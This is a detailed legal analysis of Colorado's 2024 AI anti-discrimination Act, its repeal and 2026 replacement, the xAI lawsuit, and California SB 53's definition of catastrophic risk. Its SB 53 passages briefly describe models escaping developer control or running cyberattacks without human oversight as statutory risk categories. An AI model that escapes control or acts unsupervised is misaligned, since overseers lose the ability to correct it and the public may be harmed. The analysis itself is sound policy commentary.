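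Deployers had more explicit duties to look for risks. Each deployer needed a risk-management program that set out the principles, procedures and staff it used to identify, document and mitigate them. The program had to be reasonable in light of a recognized standard, the deployer's size and complexity, the systems it used, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. A regional clinic could therefore have run a simpler program than a national bank.

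The deployer's main written record of its search for discrimination risks was an impact assessment, which it had to repeat at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification to the system became available. If the assessment identified a risk of discrimination, the deployer had to describe the nature of that discrimination and the steps taken to mitigate it. The deployer had to keep its assessments for at least three years after it last used the system.

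The assessment had to contain only what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain. A hospital without access to the developer's training data would not have had to reconstruct it. The developer had to supply the information needed for an assessment "to the extent feasible", for instance in a model card, which is a short document describing how a model works and performs.

The Act's rules on impact assessments also required deployers to review each system at least once a year to ensure that it was "not causing algorithmic discrimination". This clause went further because it concerned actual results and did not mention known or foreseeable risks. A hospital could hardly have given that assurance without comparing how its program had treated different groups of applicants. This was probably the closest the Act came to requiring a test of outcomes, although deployers that qualified for the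 small-business exception were exempt.

Some protections applied whether or not anyone had found a risk. If a high-risk system was a substantial factor in rejecting a job applicant, the employer had to give the main reasons, let the applicant correct inaccurate personal data, and offer an appeal that allowed human review if technically feasible. Applicants who used these rights could uncover errors that the company's own checks had missed.

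The public would have seen much less than deployers or the attorney general. A company had to summarize on its website how it managed the risks, but it did not have to publish the impact assessment or a list of the risks it had found. The attorney general could require companies to hand over the underlying documents within 90 days, but the public could not have obtained them under Colorado's open-records law. Companies could also withhold trade secrets from most of the required disclosures.

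### The 90-day notice

If a developer discovered through its own testing and analysis that a deployed system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, the developer had to notify the attorney general and every deployer or other developer that it knew to have the system. The same duty applied if a deployer sent it a credible report that the system had caused discrimination. In either case, the developer had to send the notice "without unreasonable delay", and within 90 days at the latest.

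The developer's deadline for giving notice began to run only when it learned of actual or probable harm or received the deployer's report. The developer then had to disclose every known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination from the system's intended uses. For example, if a developer discovered that its loan-screening program had discriminated against women, the notice might also have had to cover a foreseeable risk of age discrimination that nobody had yet observed.

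The two triggers left some gaps. If a journalist or a rejected applicant told the developer about discrimination, neither trigger, read literally, would have applied until the developer's own testing confirmed it or a deployer reported it. A developer that found bias in its own testing did not have to send a notice as long as nobody had deployed the system, although it still had to disclose the risk in its documentation.

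A deployer had to notify only the attorney general, within 90 days of discovering, by any means, that its system had caused discrimination. Probable discrimination did not trigger this duty. The clause did not require the deployer to tell the developer, so a developer might not have heard about a problem that one of its customers had already reported to the state.

### The presumption and the defense

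The Act's rebuttable presumption is worded in a slightly circular way. To earn the presumption that it had used reasonable care, a company had to comply with "this section", which included the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, the Act required a company to show that it had used reasonable care before a court would presume it. A court would probably have avoided this result by looking only at the specific requirements, such as documentation and the impact assessment.

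Because the presumption was rebuttable, a company could have completed all the required paperwork and still been found liable. The attorney general could have shown, for example, that a developer supplied every required document but ignored test results pointing to serious bias. The presumption also applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so a rejected applicant suing under an older anti-discrimination law would not have had to overcome it.

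Some small deployers would have had less to do to earn the presumption, because the Act excused them from the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the public statement. To qualify, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 full-time employees, not train the system on its own data, use the system only in ways the developer had disclosed, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had provided.

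The affirmative defense was for companies that had found and cured their own violations, so it would not have helped a company that first learned of the problem from the attorney general's complaint. The company also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with a recognized standard. The Act named two: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization. The attorney general could look to either one when judging a deployer's risk-management program, but the defense required compliance with both, unless the company followed another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act or one that the attorney general had designated. A company with an adequate program could therefore still have failed to qualify for the defense.

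### How the wording changed in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's introduced bill already contained a duty for developers and deployers to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks. This wording was in the clauses that would have become law, so it was not added by later amendments to soften the duty. The bill's summary described the duty more broadly, as using reasonable care to "avoid algorithmic discrimination".

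The confusion is understandable because the old summary still appeared on the Colorado General Assembly's later version with the House amendments, though with a note that it described only the bill as introduced. The signed Act's section headings also still use "avoid." A duty to use reasonable care to avoid discrimination would have worked in much the same way, since courts consider what was foreseeable when they decide whether someone was careful. The Act's longer wording made this explicit and gave companies a category of risks to document.

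The amendments made important changes to the text around the phrase. According to Plural Policy's timeline of the bill, *SB24 205* (2024), the Senate received it on April 10, 2024, and the Judiciary Committee sent on an amended version two weeks later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (L.001) replaced the whole text, and its *Senate Floor Amendment* (L.003) replaced it again. Senator Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, proposed L.003 for the floor debate, and the signed Act follows most of it.

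| | Introduced bill | L.001 | L.003 | Signed Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |
| Developer's duty of care | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks | No change | Adds "intended and contracted uses" | As in L.003 |
| Discrimination exists when AI | "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact | No change | No change in substance | "results in" unlawful treatment or impact |
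| A substantial modification creates | Any new risk, even potentially | A new reasonably foreseeable risk | As in L.001 | As in L.001 |
| Developer's notice covers | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks | Known risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks | As in L.003 |
| Impact assessment describes steps to | Eliminate risks | Mitigate risks | Mitigate risks | Mitigate risks |
| Defense requires a cure | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | No | Yes, with no deadline |

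For developers, the most important change was that the signed Act limited their duty of care to intended and contracted uses. The introduced bill would have required a developer to consider foreseeable misuse by its customers. The Act required it to warn deployers about harmful uses it knew of, but its duty of care did not cover those uses.

The new definition of discrimination mattered most for the notices. Under the earlier definition, an AI system that materially increased the risk of unlawful treatment counted as discriminatory. The general duty therefore covered the risk of a risk, and a deployer that discovered only a heightened risk might have had to report it as discrimination. Under the signed Act, discrimination required an unlawful result. The change came after amendment L.003, which still contained the older wording.

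Amendment L.001 briefly limited the developer's notice to known risks, the standard the legislature chose for developers' disclosures two years later. L.003 restored foreseeable risks to the notice. It also made the presumption harder to earn by adding compliance with the attorney general's rules as a condition. Most of the changes to the duties themselves favored companies, but not all of the amendments did.

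### An example: 400 job applicants

Suppose the Act had taken effect, and a software company had sold a hospital a program that scores applicants for office jobs. A recruiter interviews only the applicants the program advances. Even though the recruiter makes the final choice, the Act would have applied, because it covered AI output that helped make a decision and could have changed the outcome.

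The software company trained the program on the résumés of people employers had previously hired. Before anyone tests it, neither company knows of a particular problem. But a reasonable developer would anticipate that the program might copy old hiring patterns and give lower scores to people with career breaks, many of whom are mothers. A risk of sex discrimination is therefore reasonably foreseeable.

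That is enough to trigger most of the Act's duties. The developer must take reasonable care, which here would almost certainly include comparing scores for men and women. It must also warn the hospital about the risk in its documentation, describe there any measures taken against it, and explain on its website how it manages such risks. The hospital must also take reasonable care, include the risk in its risk management program and analyze it in the impact assessment. Neither has to notify the attorney general.

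On March 1, the developer analyzes the program's first 400 real applicants, of whom 200 are men and 200 are women. The program has advanced 60 men and 40 women:

60 ÷ 200 = 30% of men

40 ÷ 200 = 20% of women

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

The ratio is below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that federal agencies published in 1978. Under the guideline, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The program would have had to advance 48 women to reach the threshold. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a gap at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time if the program were equally likely to advance men and women. With 20 applicants in each group instead of 200, the same percentages could easily be a coincidence.

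The developer now knows of a risk of sex discrimination, but not yet whether the program has discriminated as the Act defined it, because the Act covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact and did not adopt the four-fifths guideline as its test. Under federal employment law, an employer can sometimes justify a selection method with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

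The new knowledge changes what reasonable care requires. Before March 1, a general warning and a plan to test might have been defensible. Afterward, the developer needs to find the cause and respond to it. Its documentation for new customers must also disclose what the developer has learned, and can no longer describe the problem as theoretical.

The 90-day period starts on March 1 if the figures make it "reasonably likely" that the program has caused unlawful discrimination. The developer might argue that it needs to investigate first. If it finds on March 20 that the program deducts points for career breaks, and that career breaks do not predict job performance, the period has certainly started by then. The attorney general could still argue for March 1, so a cautious developer would send its notice by May 30, 90 days after the first result. It would also have to send the notice to the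 hospital and every other customer it knows is using the program.

Once the hospital receives the notice, it knows of the risk, and reasonable care might require it to stop relying on the scores or to have the recruiter read the rejected applications. Its own duty to notify the attorney general begins only when it discovers that the program *has caused* discrimination. The ratio alone might not be enough to establish that, but the ratio together with the finding about career breaks probably would be.

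If the developer had instead obtained the same figures from 400 old résumés before selling the program, the risk would still have been known, and the developer would have had to disclose it to the hospital and take reasonable care to correct it. But the developer would have owed no 90-day notice, because nobody would have deployed the program yet. If the developer had never tested the program, it would have made no discovery that could trigger the notice requirement. The attorney general would then have had to argue that the risk was foreseeable and that a careful developer would have tested for it.

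Suppose the developer then removes the deduction for career breaks and reruns the 400 applications. The program now advances 55 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.91. The update would count as a substantial modification only if it created a new foreseeable risk, for example by giving more weight to unpaid internships that poorer applicants could not afford. In that case, the hospital would need a new impact assessment within 90 days after the update became available.

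The repair might also support the affirmative defense, since the developer found the fault through its own review. But the 20-person gap in the first round means some women probably lost an interview because of the program, and correcting the software doesn't help them. L.001 would have required a company using the defense to provide evidence that it had mitigated any harm. The signed Act required only that the company "cures" the violation, without defining the word. The hospital could reduce the uncertainty by inviting the women the corrected program would have advanced to interview.

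## Why did Colorado repeal that duty before it took effect, and what replaced it?

Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the 2024 Act in May of that year, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quoted both statements in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which asked a federal court to block the Act. xAI chose quotations that helped its case, but Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* also reports the governor's reservations.

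### From signing to repeal

A bill to remove the duty of care failed in the 2025 regular session. That May, Polis, Weiser, three members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked the legislature to postpone the Act until January 2027. In August, Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, described it as "really problematic". Polis called a special session the same month, but Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that criticism stalled every proposal. Days before the session closed, Rodriguez suggested moving the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The legislature agreed but did not change the duties.

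Polis then convened a work group of technology companies, other businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. Its draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026), replaced the whole Act instead of amending it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) dates the proposal to March 17 and describes it as much narrower and closer to California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

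Legislators introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, with less than two weeks of the session left. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on May 12, again 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill two days later.

Federal pressure probably sped up the repeal, but it didn't start it. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the replacement effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration, which criticized laws like Colorado's in December 2025, but by then the state's own leaders had been trying to change the Act for 18 months. xAI didn't sue until April 9, 2026, about three weeks after the work group published its draft and almost two years after Polis first objected.

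The 2026 Act contains no explanation for dropping "reasonably foreseeable". The phrase was removed along with the duties that contained it, so the repeal is weak evidence that legislators found the phrase itself unworkable.

### The objections to the 2024 Act

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* explains that xAI challenged the Act as vague under the Due Process Clause. In its opening summary of the claim, xAI said the Act failed to adequately define three terms: "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". It did not name "reasonably foreseeable" there, which is unsurprising because judges have applied the idea to landlords, prisons and truck drivers for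 decades, and a company that called it meaningless would be attacking much of negligence law.

The other terms were easier to attack as vague. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so a developer had to know what discrimination law prohibited in hiring, lending, housing and every other field it sold to. xAI also complained that the legislature had left the attorney general, the only person who could enforce the Act, to settle its meaning by rule. Agencies often clarify statutes this way, and good rules can cure vagueness, but Attorney General Weiser had not yet adopted any, and the duties would take effect in less than three months.

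Technology companies' criticisms included cost and damage to innovation, according to StateScoop. The risk phrase contributed to the cost because a company can list the risks it knows about by going through its own files, but it has to investigate to find the ones it ought to have foreseen. Most deployers would have had to repeat that work every year for each system. The Act let smaller and simpler organizations run simpler programs and excused some small deployers from the paperwork, but this would have done little for a mid-sized company with a dozen automated systems and no compliance staff.

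The Justice Department raised a third objection, that the Act required AI companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact". This occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others, like the deduction for career breaks in the earlier hiring example.

The Act did cover such cases, but the complaint makes the duty sound stricter than it was. The duty applied only if the impact was unlawful, and it required reasonable care rather than equal results. Still, a company would have had to predict which disparities a court would find unlawful, which can be difficult even for employment lawyers.

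The best argument for the old wording is that developers and employers can find discrimination that a rejected applicant can't, because they can compare thousands of decisions and the applicant sees only one. If the law covers only what they already know, they have less reason to make that comparison.

Consumer advocates sat on the work group, so the 2026 Act was not purely an industry draft. They were still dissatisfied afterward. In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Weiser to write stronger rules under the Act.

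### xAI's lawsuit

Besides vagueness, xAI pleaded three constitutional grounds against the 2024 Act: free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection.

On free speech, xAI argued that Colorado would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, tells people about subjects such as race, and to publish statements about discrimination that it would not otherwise make. NetChoice, a technology trade association, similarly argued that every stage of building an AI model involves editorial judgment. These arguments are more persuasive for an essay written by a chatbot than for a number that ranks job applicants. The Act covered Grok only because people might use it in decisions such as hiring, and xAI pointed out that employers can use it to screen résumés.

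The commerce argument relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state may regulate or burden business beyond its borders. xAI, a Nevada company with its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, objected that the Act applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, whether or not that use was foreseeable. The objection fits the Act's broad definition of a covered system better than its duty of care, which for developers extended only to risks from intended and contracted uses. xAI also acknowledged that it has customers in Colorado, which makes it harder to argue that the state was regulating a company with no connection to it.

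xAI based its equal-protection claim on an exception in the Act's definition of discrimination. The Act did not count it as discrimination to use an AI system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was forbidding some unequal treatment while promoting another kind. The Justice Department made a similar claim when it moved to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention against a state's regulation of AI. Even if the claim had succeeded, a court might have struck out only the exception and kept the duty to look for risks.

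Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case on April 27, before a judge could consider any of this, at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the order barred the state from investigating or penalizing violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the Act. Weiser had also voluntarily promised not to enforce the Act, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

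Those two assurances mattered because the old duties remained law for the six months before the repeal took effect. In practice, a company that ignored those duties faced little risk of state enforcement.

HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI was to request an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopted either new legislation or rules under the old Act. If the signing on May 14 started that period, it ended on June 11. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the constitutional claims. Once the repeal takes effect, most of those claims will concern a law no longer in force unless xAI revises them to challenge the new Act.

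### The executive order and the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer, a law firm, describes it as setting up a process to discourage such laws, challenge them and possibly override them with federal law. The Justice Department repeated the order's policy concerns when it joined xAI's case. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state statute.

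On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement after Colorado had passed its replacement. The statement acknowledged the changes but asserted that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law might preempt it. Arnold & Porter traces the concern to the 2026 Act's provisions on liability for discrimination. The FTC's theory is that these provisions pressure developers to alter a model's outputs, and that the alterations might violate the federal ban on deceptive practices.

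Those provisions mostly refer to discrimination law that Colorado already had, and employers have always had a reason to change a selection method that unlawfully excludes women. If that pressure is enough for preemption, the theory would be hard to limit to AI statutes. The public could comment on the proposal until July 31. Even a final policy statement would only give the FTC's reading of federal law, and a court would still have to decide whether that reading is right.

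None of this directly affects the duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. xAI's Colorado case concerns only one Act, and there is no obvious way to make a similar equal-protection claim against laws about mass deaths and billion-dollar damage. The federal government could try to use the executive order's process against a frontier law, but as of December 2026 it doesn't appear to have challenged any of the three in court.

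The free-speech argument could also be used against California's SB 53. xAI has separately sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the trial court refused to block that law, and the dispute went to appeal. If an appeals court decided that California cannot compel developers to publish such information, a developer could make much the same argument against SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework.

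### What the 2026 Act requires

The new Act contains no duty to use reasonable care against discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* lists other duties that the legislature dropped: risk-management programs, impact assessments and the report to the attorney general on known or reasonably foreseeable risks. A developer that discovers its program has discriminated no longer has to notify the state, which the repealed law required within 90 days.

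Most of the remaining duties concern the person affected by a decision. A deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct factual errors in the data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the result. The reviewer must have authority to overrule the system and must not "default to the system output".

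These rights are more useful for correcting individual mistakes than for exposing patterns. In the earlier example of 400 job applicants, a rejected woman might learn that her career break counted against her, but the explanation would not show her that the program had advanced 30% of the men and 20% of the women.

The Act excludes many routine tools and decisions, but its definition is not confined to AI, so Arnold & Porter warn that it could include conventional scoring software. Hospitals and other organizations under federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except in decisions about employment, so the hospital that scores job applicants would still have to comply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), comparing the Act with California's privacy rules in *A view from DC*, points out that it has no exemption for small companies.

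### What developers must still disclose

Developers must still give deployers documentation, but the legislature reduced what goes into it. The table compares the wording of the two Acts.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | "reasonably foreseeable uses" | "intended uses" | The developer need not predict other uses |
| Harmful uses | "known harmful or inappropriate uses" | The same words | None |
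| Limitations | Known or reasonably foreseeable | "known limitations" | Foreseeable limitations drop out |
| Risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination from intended uses | "known risks" | Foreseeable risks drop out, but "risks" no longer means only discrimination |
| Testing | How the developer evaluated the system before offering it | No equivalent | The deployer may not learn whether anyone tested for bias |
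| Mitigation | Measures taken against known or reasonably foreseeable risks | Notice of changes to "risk mitigation" | The developer need not describe its original measures |

The new wording is broader in one respect. If a developer knows that its loan program gives erratic scores to people who have borrowed very little, the 2026 Act requires it to warn the bank, whether or not the errors fall on a protected group. The corresponding risk clause of the 2024 Act covered only discrimination, although the developer might still have had to mention the errors as a limitation.

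The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 text does not contain the word "foreseeable." The closest wording is the "knows or reasonably should know" test for software updates. A developer that retrains its hiring program on new data should realize that the scores will probably change, so it must announce the update. But if it doesn't test the new version and doesn't know that the program now favors younger applicants, it has no known risk to include in the announcement.

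A developer that didn't know of a limitation at first may have to disclose it later, because it must also tell deployers within a reasonable time about changes to the system's limitations. If a hospital complains that the program keeps rejecting older nurses and the developer confirms it, the natural reading is that the developer must then warn its other customers.

### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

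The 2026 Act leaves discrimination suits to older laws, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, but adds rules on liability. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" under those laws for a decision that an automated system materially influenced, and a court must then decide each company's share of the fault.

Suppose a rejected applicant proves discrimination and a court awards her $100,000. It finds the hospital 70% at fault, because it ignored warnings about the program, and the developer 30% at fault. Their shares are:

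0.70 × $100,000 = $70,000 for the hospital

0.30 × $100,000 = $30,000 for the developer

If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may be unable to collect its $30,000 share. She could collect the full amount from the hospital only under *joint and several liability*, which makes each defendant responsible for the whole sum. The 2026 Act does not create this rule but preserves it where existing law allows it.

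A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The "or" means that any one of these is enough, which removes the ambiguity of "intended and contracted uses" in the 2024 Act. A developer that advertises a program for layoffs can no longer avoid liability by pointing to a contract that mentions only hiring. If a hospital decides entirely on its own to use the program for layoffs, the developer is not liable under these provisions.

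The 2026 Act limits how companies can change these shares by contract. Software vendors often ask customers to indemnify them, or cover their legal losses. The Act voids such a promise if it would make one party pay for the other's own part in unlawful discrimination. A developer that made the required disclosures can still enforce an indemnity if the customer used the system for something the developer never intended or offered. Either company may also buy insurance.

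It is less clear how much these provisions add to a developer's legal exposure. They depend on someone being able to sue a developer under state discrimination law, yet the Act disclaims any new private right to sue. A software company may well argue that a statute about employers does not apply to it, since it never employed or rejected anyone. The Colorado courts will have to decide whether "may be held liable" defeats that argument or only describes the result when older law already covers the developer.

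Foreseeability could matter again when a court divides blame. The Act doesn't define relative fault, and it would be odd for a court to assign it without considering what each company could have anticipated. A developer that could have found the career-break problem with an afternoon's testing seems more at fault than one whose customer introduced the problem later. So although a developer can comply with the disclosure duty without looking for bias, it still has a financial reason to look. The strength of that reason depends on whether rejected applicants learn enough to sue.

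### The rules under the 2026 Act

The legislature told the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what deployers must disclose after an adverse decision and on the rights to correction and review. It also allowed him to adopt other rules. It gave his department $46,190 for the work, assuming the Act would require two-fifths of a full-time position.

Weiser's office began by asking for informal comments. According to Ogletree, an employment law firm, it asked, among other questions, whether the rules should spell out what developers disclose about known limitations. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft released on August 11, also covers a separate new law on chatbots. The draft would require developers' disclosures to give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate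 expectations" of the system's known limitations and risks, so a one-line warning that AI can be biased would be unlikely to suffice.

The August draft would not require the developer to test for anything, but it does call on developers to explain how to monitor the system, including by analyzing aggregate data where appropriate. A hospital that followed those instructions could discover the gap between men and women. The draft would also require a company that builds its product on another company's decision system to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The second company would then know about any risk the original developer had written down.

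Attorney General Weiser's office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Weiser's office had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement doesn't define those words or bind the office later.

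Crenshaw's other main objection concerned when a system "materially influences" a decision, the test for whether the Act applies. The October draft would presume that a system had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person the decision was about, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may reject a weak applicant for her own reasons and happen to agree with the program. The objection is partly fair, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter had reviewed the application independently. Without some presumption, the attorney general would often have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

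Crenshaw did not expect the final rules until shortly before the deadline. On November 20, 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the date the Act would begin to apply.

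## What risks must developers assess under California's SB 53?

Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". A large frontier developer does not have to plan for, assess or tell the public about a danger that falls outside that definition. The definition also affects which accidents the developer must report to the state and when the law protects an employee who raises a concern.

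### The definition, condition by condition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the risk to be foreseeable. A developer could hardly claim that AI-enabled hacking, a biological attack or a loss of control was unforeseeable, because the legislature named all three in its findings. The developer could more easily dispute whether a particular mechanism was foreseeable, such as a new way around its safeguards. But in cases like *Derdiarian*, courts looked mainly at whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

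The risk must also be material, which probably serves mainly to exclude dangers that are too unlikely to matter. In other areas of law, "material" often refers to how serious a harm would be, but the definition here already requires mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, so the word would add nothing if it referred only to severity. The Act doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. A developer could fairly call a one-in-a-billion chance of a mass poisoning immaterial, but not a one-in-a-hundred chance.

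The developer's own activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. If a terrorist group already has a chemist and a laboratory, a model that solves a step where the chemist was stuck contributes materially, while one that only corrects the spelling in the group's notes contributes almost nothing. Development, storage, use and deployment all count, so the developer must also consider models that only its own staff use and the possibility that someone will steal a stored model.

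The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. "Property" includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count. A separate section excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million in equipment and data and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count toward the threshold.

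All the harm must come from a single incident. Suppose a model acting alone tricks 200,000 people out of $10,000 each over the course of a year:

200,000 × $10,000 = $2,000,000,000

The total is twice the threshold, but the developer would argue that these were 200,000 separate thefts. The attorney general would answer that they were one incident because one runaway model caused them all. A July 2025 version of the bill also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have settled the question in the attorney general's favor. The legislature removed those words, which helps the developer.

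The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model: helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists mass harm and these kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both. If a model's faulty maintenance advice to an airline caused a crash that killed 200 people, the definition would not cover it, even if the crash was foreseeable.

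The requirement that a cyberattack have "no meaningful human oversight" leaves a large gap. If criminals use a model as an assistant, approve each step and do $2 billion of damage, they are supervising it, so the attack falls outside the definition unless the model also escapes someone's control. The definition does cover help with a biological weapon, even when a human closely supervises the model.

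Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A model that repeats a textbook's description of a toxin is therefore no concern of the Act. One that combines facts from 40 papers into a working recipe probably is, since nobody has published the recipe. A developer also can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.
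- **Lawful federal activity.** If the military lawfully uses a model in an operation that kills more than 50 people, that risk is outside the Act.
- **Other software.** Harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly repeats the main definition.

### "And" instead of "or"

SB 53 covers only risks that are both foreseeable and material. Colorado's 2024 Act was broader in this respect because a risk needed only to be known or reasonably foreseeable. Suppose a company's system could fail in ten ways. The company knows about three, a reasonable company would have anticipated four more, and nobody could have anticipated the other three. Colorado's phrase would cover seven. The same seven are foreseeable under California's phrase, but if only two are material, it covers two. This example compares only the wording,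 since the two states were regulating different harms.

Although SB 53 omits the word "known", a danger revealed only by a developer's private tests is still foreseeable, because a reasonable developer with the same results would foresee it. The developer can, however, set aside a known risk that it fairly considers immaterial. Colorado's duty of care had no exception for immaterial risks, although the care it required would have depended partly on how serious the risk was.

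### From the definition to the duties

In its frontier AI framework, a large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" ten matters: outside standards, capability thresholds, mitigations, decisions to release a model, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, cybersecurity, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from its own use of its models.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the result. But the developer chooses the thresholds itself. For example, making a certain pathogen might take five difficult steps, and a new model might be able to guide a biology graduate through two of them. A developer whose framework sets the threshold at three steps would not have to add safeguards under that framework, while a competitor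 with an identical model and a threshold of one step would, and both could be complying with SB 53.

The word "approaches" gives developers still more freedom. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary posted on an online forum, puts the word in quotation marks when listing the duties. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A developer that wrote "we do not use outside evaluators" would arguably have described its approach to third-party assessment.

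The developer must publish, with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summaries of the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

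A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it never releases. It sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the risks of internal use, but the public cannot obtain that summary under the state's open-records law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that this kind of reporting duty rewards companies for skipping assessments unless the law also sets minimum requirements for those assessments. SB 53 limits the problem slightly by requiring developers to carry out any regular internal tests they have promised in their frameworks.

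### Is there a general duty to look for risks?

One could argue that SB 53 requires developers to identify every foreseeable catastrophic risk. The best support is legislative finding (p), which concerns "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The legislature also told courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. And it defined a frontier AI framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, which a developer can hardly do without identifying them.

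The argument probably fails. Courts generally use findings to interpret unclear provisions, not to create new duties, and finding (p), read in full, weighs against the argument. In it, the legislature stated its intent to create more transparency, "but" added that safety would also depend on due care, which suggests that due care is separate from what the Act requires. The penalty section is stronger evidence, because it covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not carelessness in looking for risks.

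The Act does, however, impose a narrower duty to have a method that addresses catastrophic risks, though it lets the developer decide how good that method is. If a developer's framework ignored biological weapons, the attorney general could argue that the document did not meet the statutory definition of a framework. But if the developer described a plausible test for biological risks, ran it as promised and missed a dangerous capability, it would be hard to identify a violation.

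A developer can also bind itself to more than the Act requires. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers. The complaint alleges a legal violation only because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

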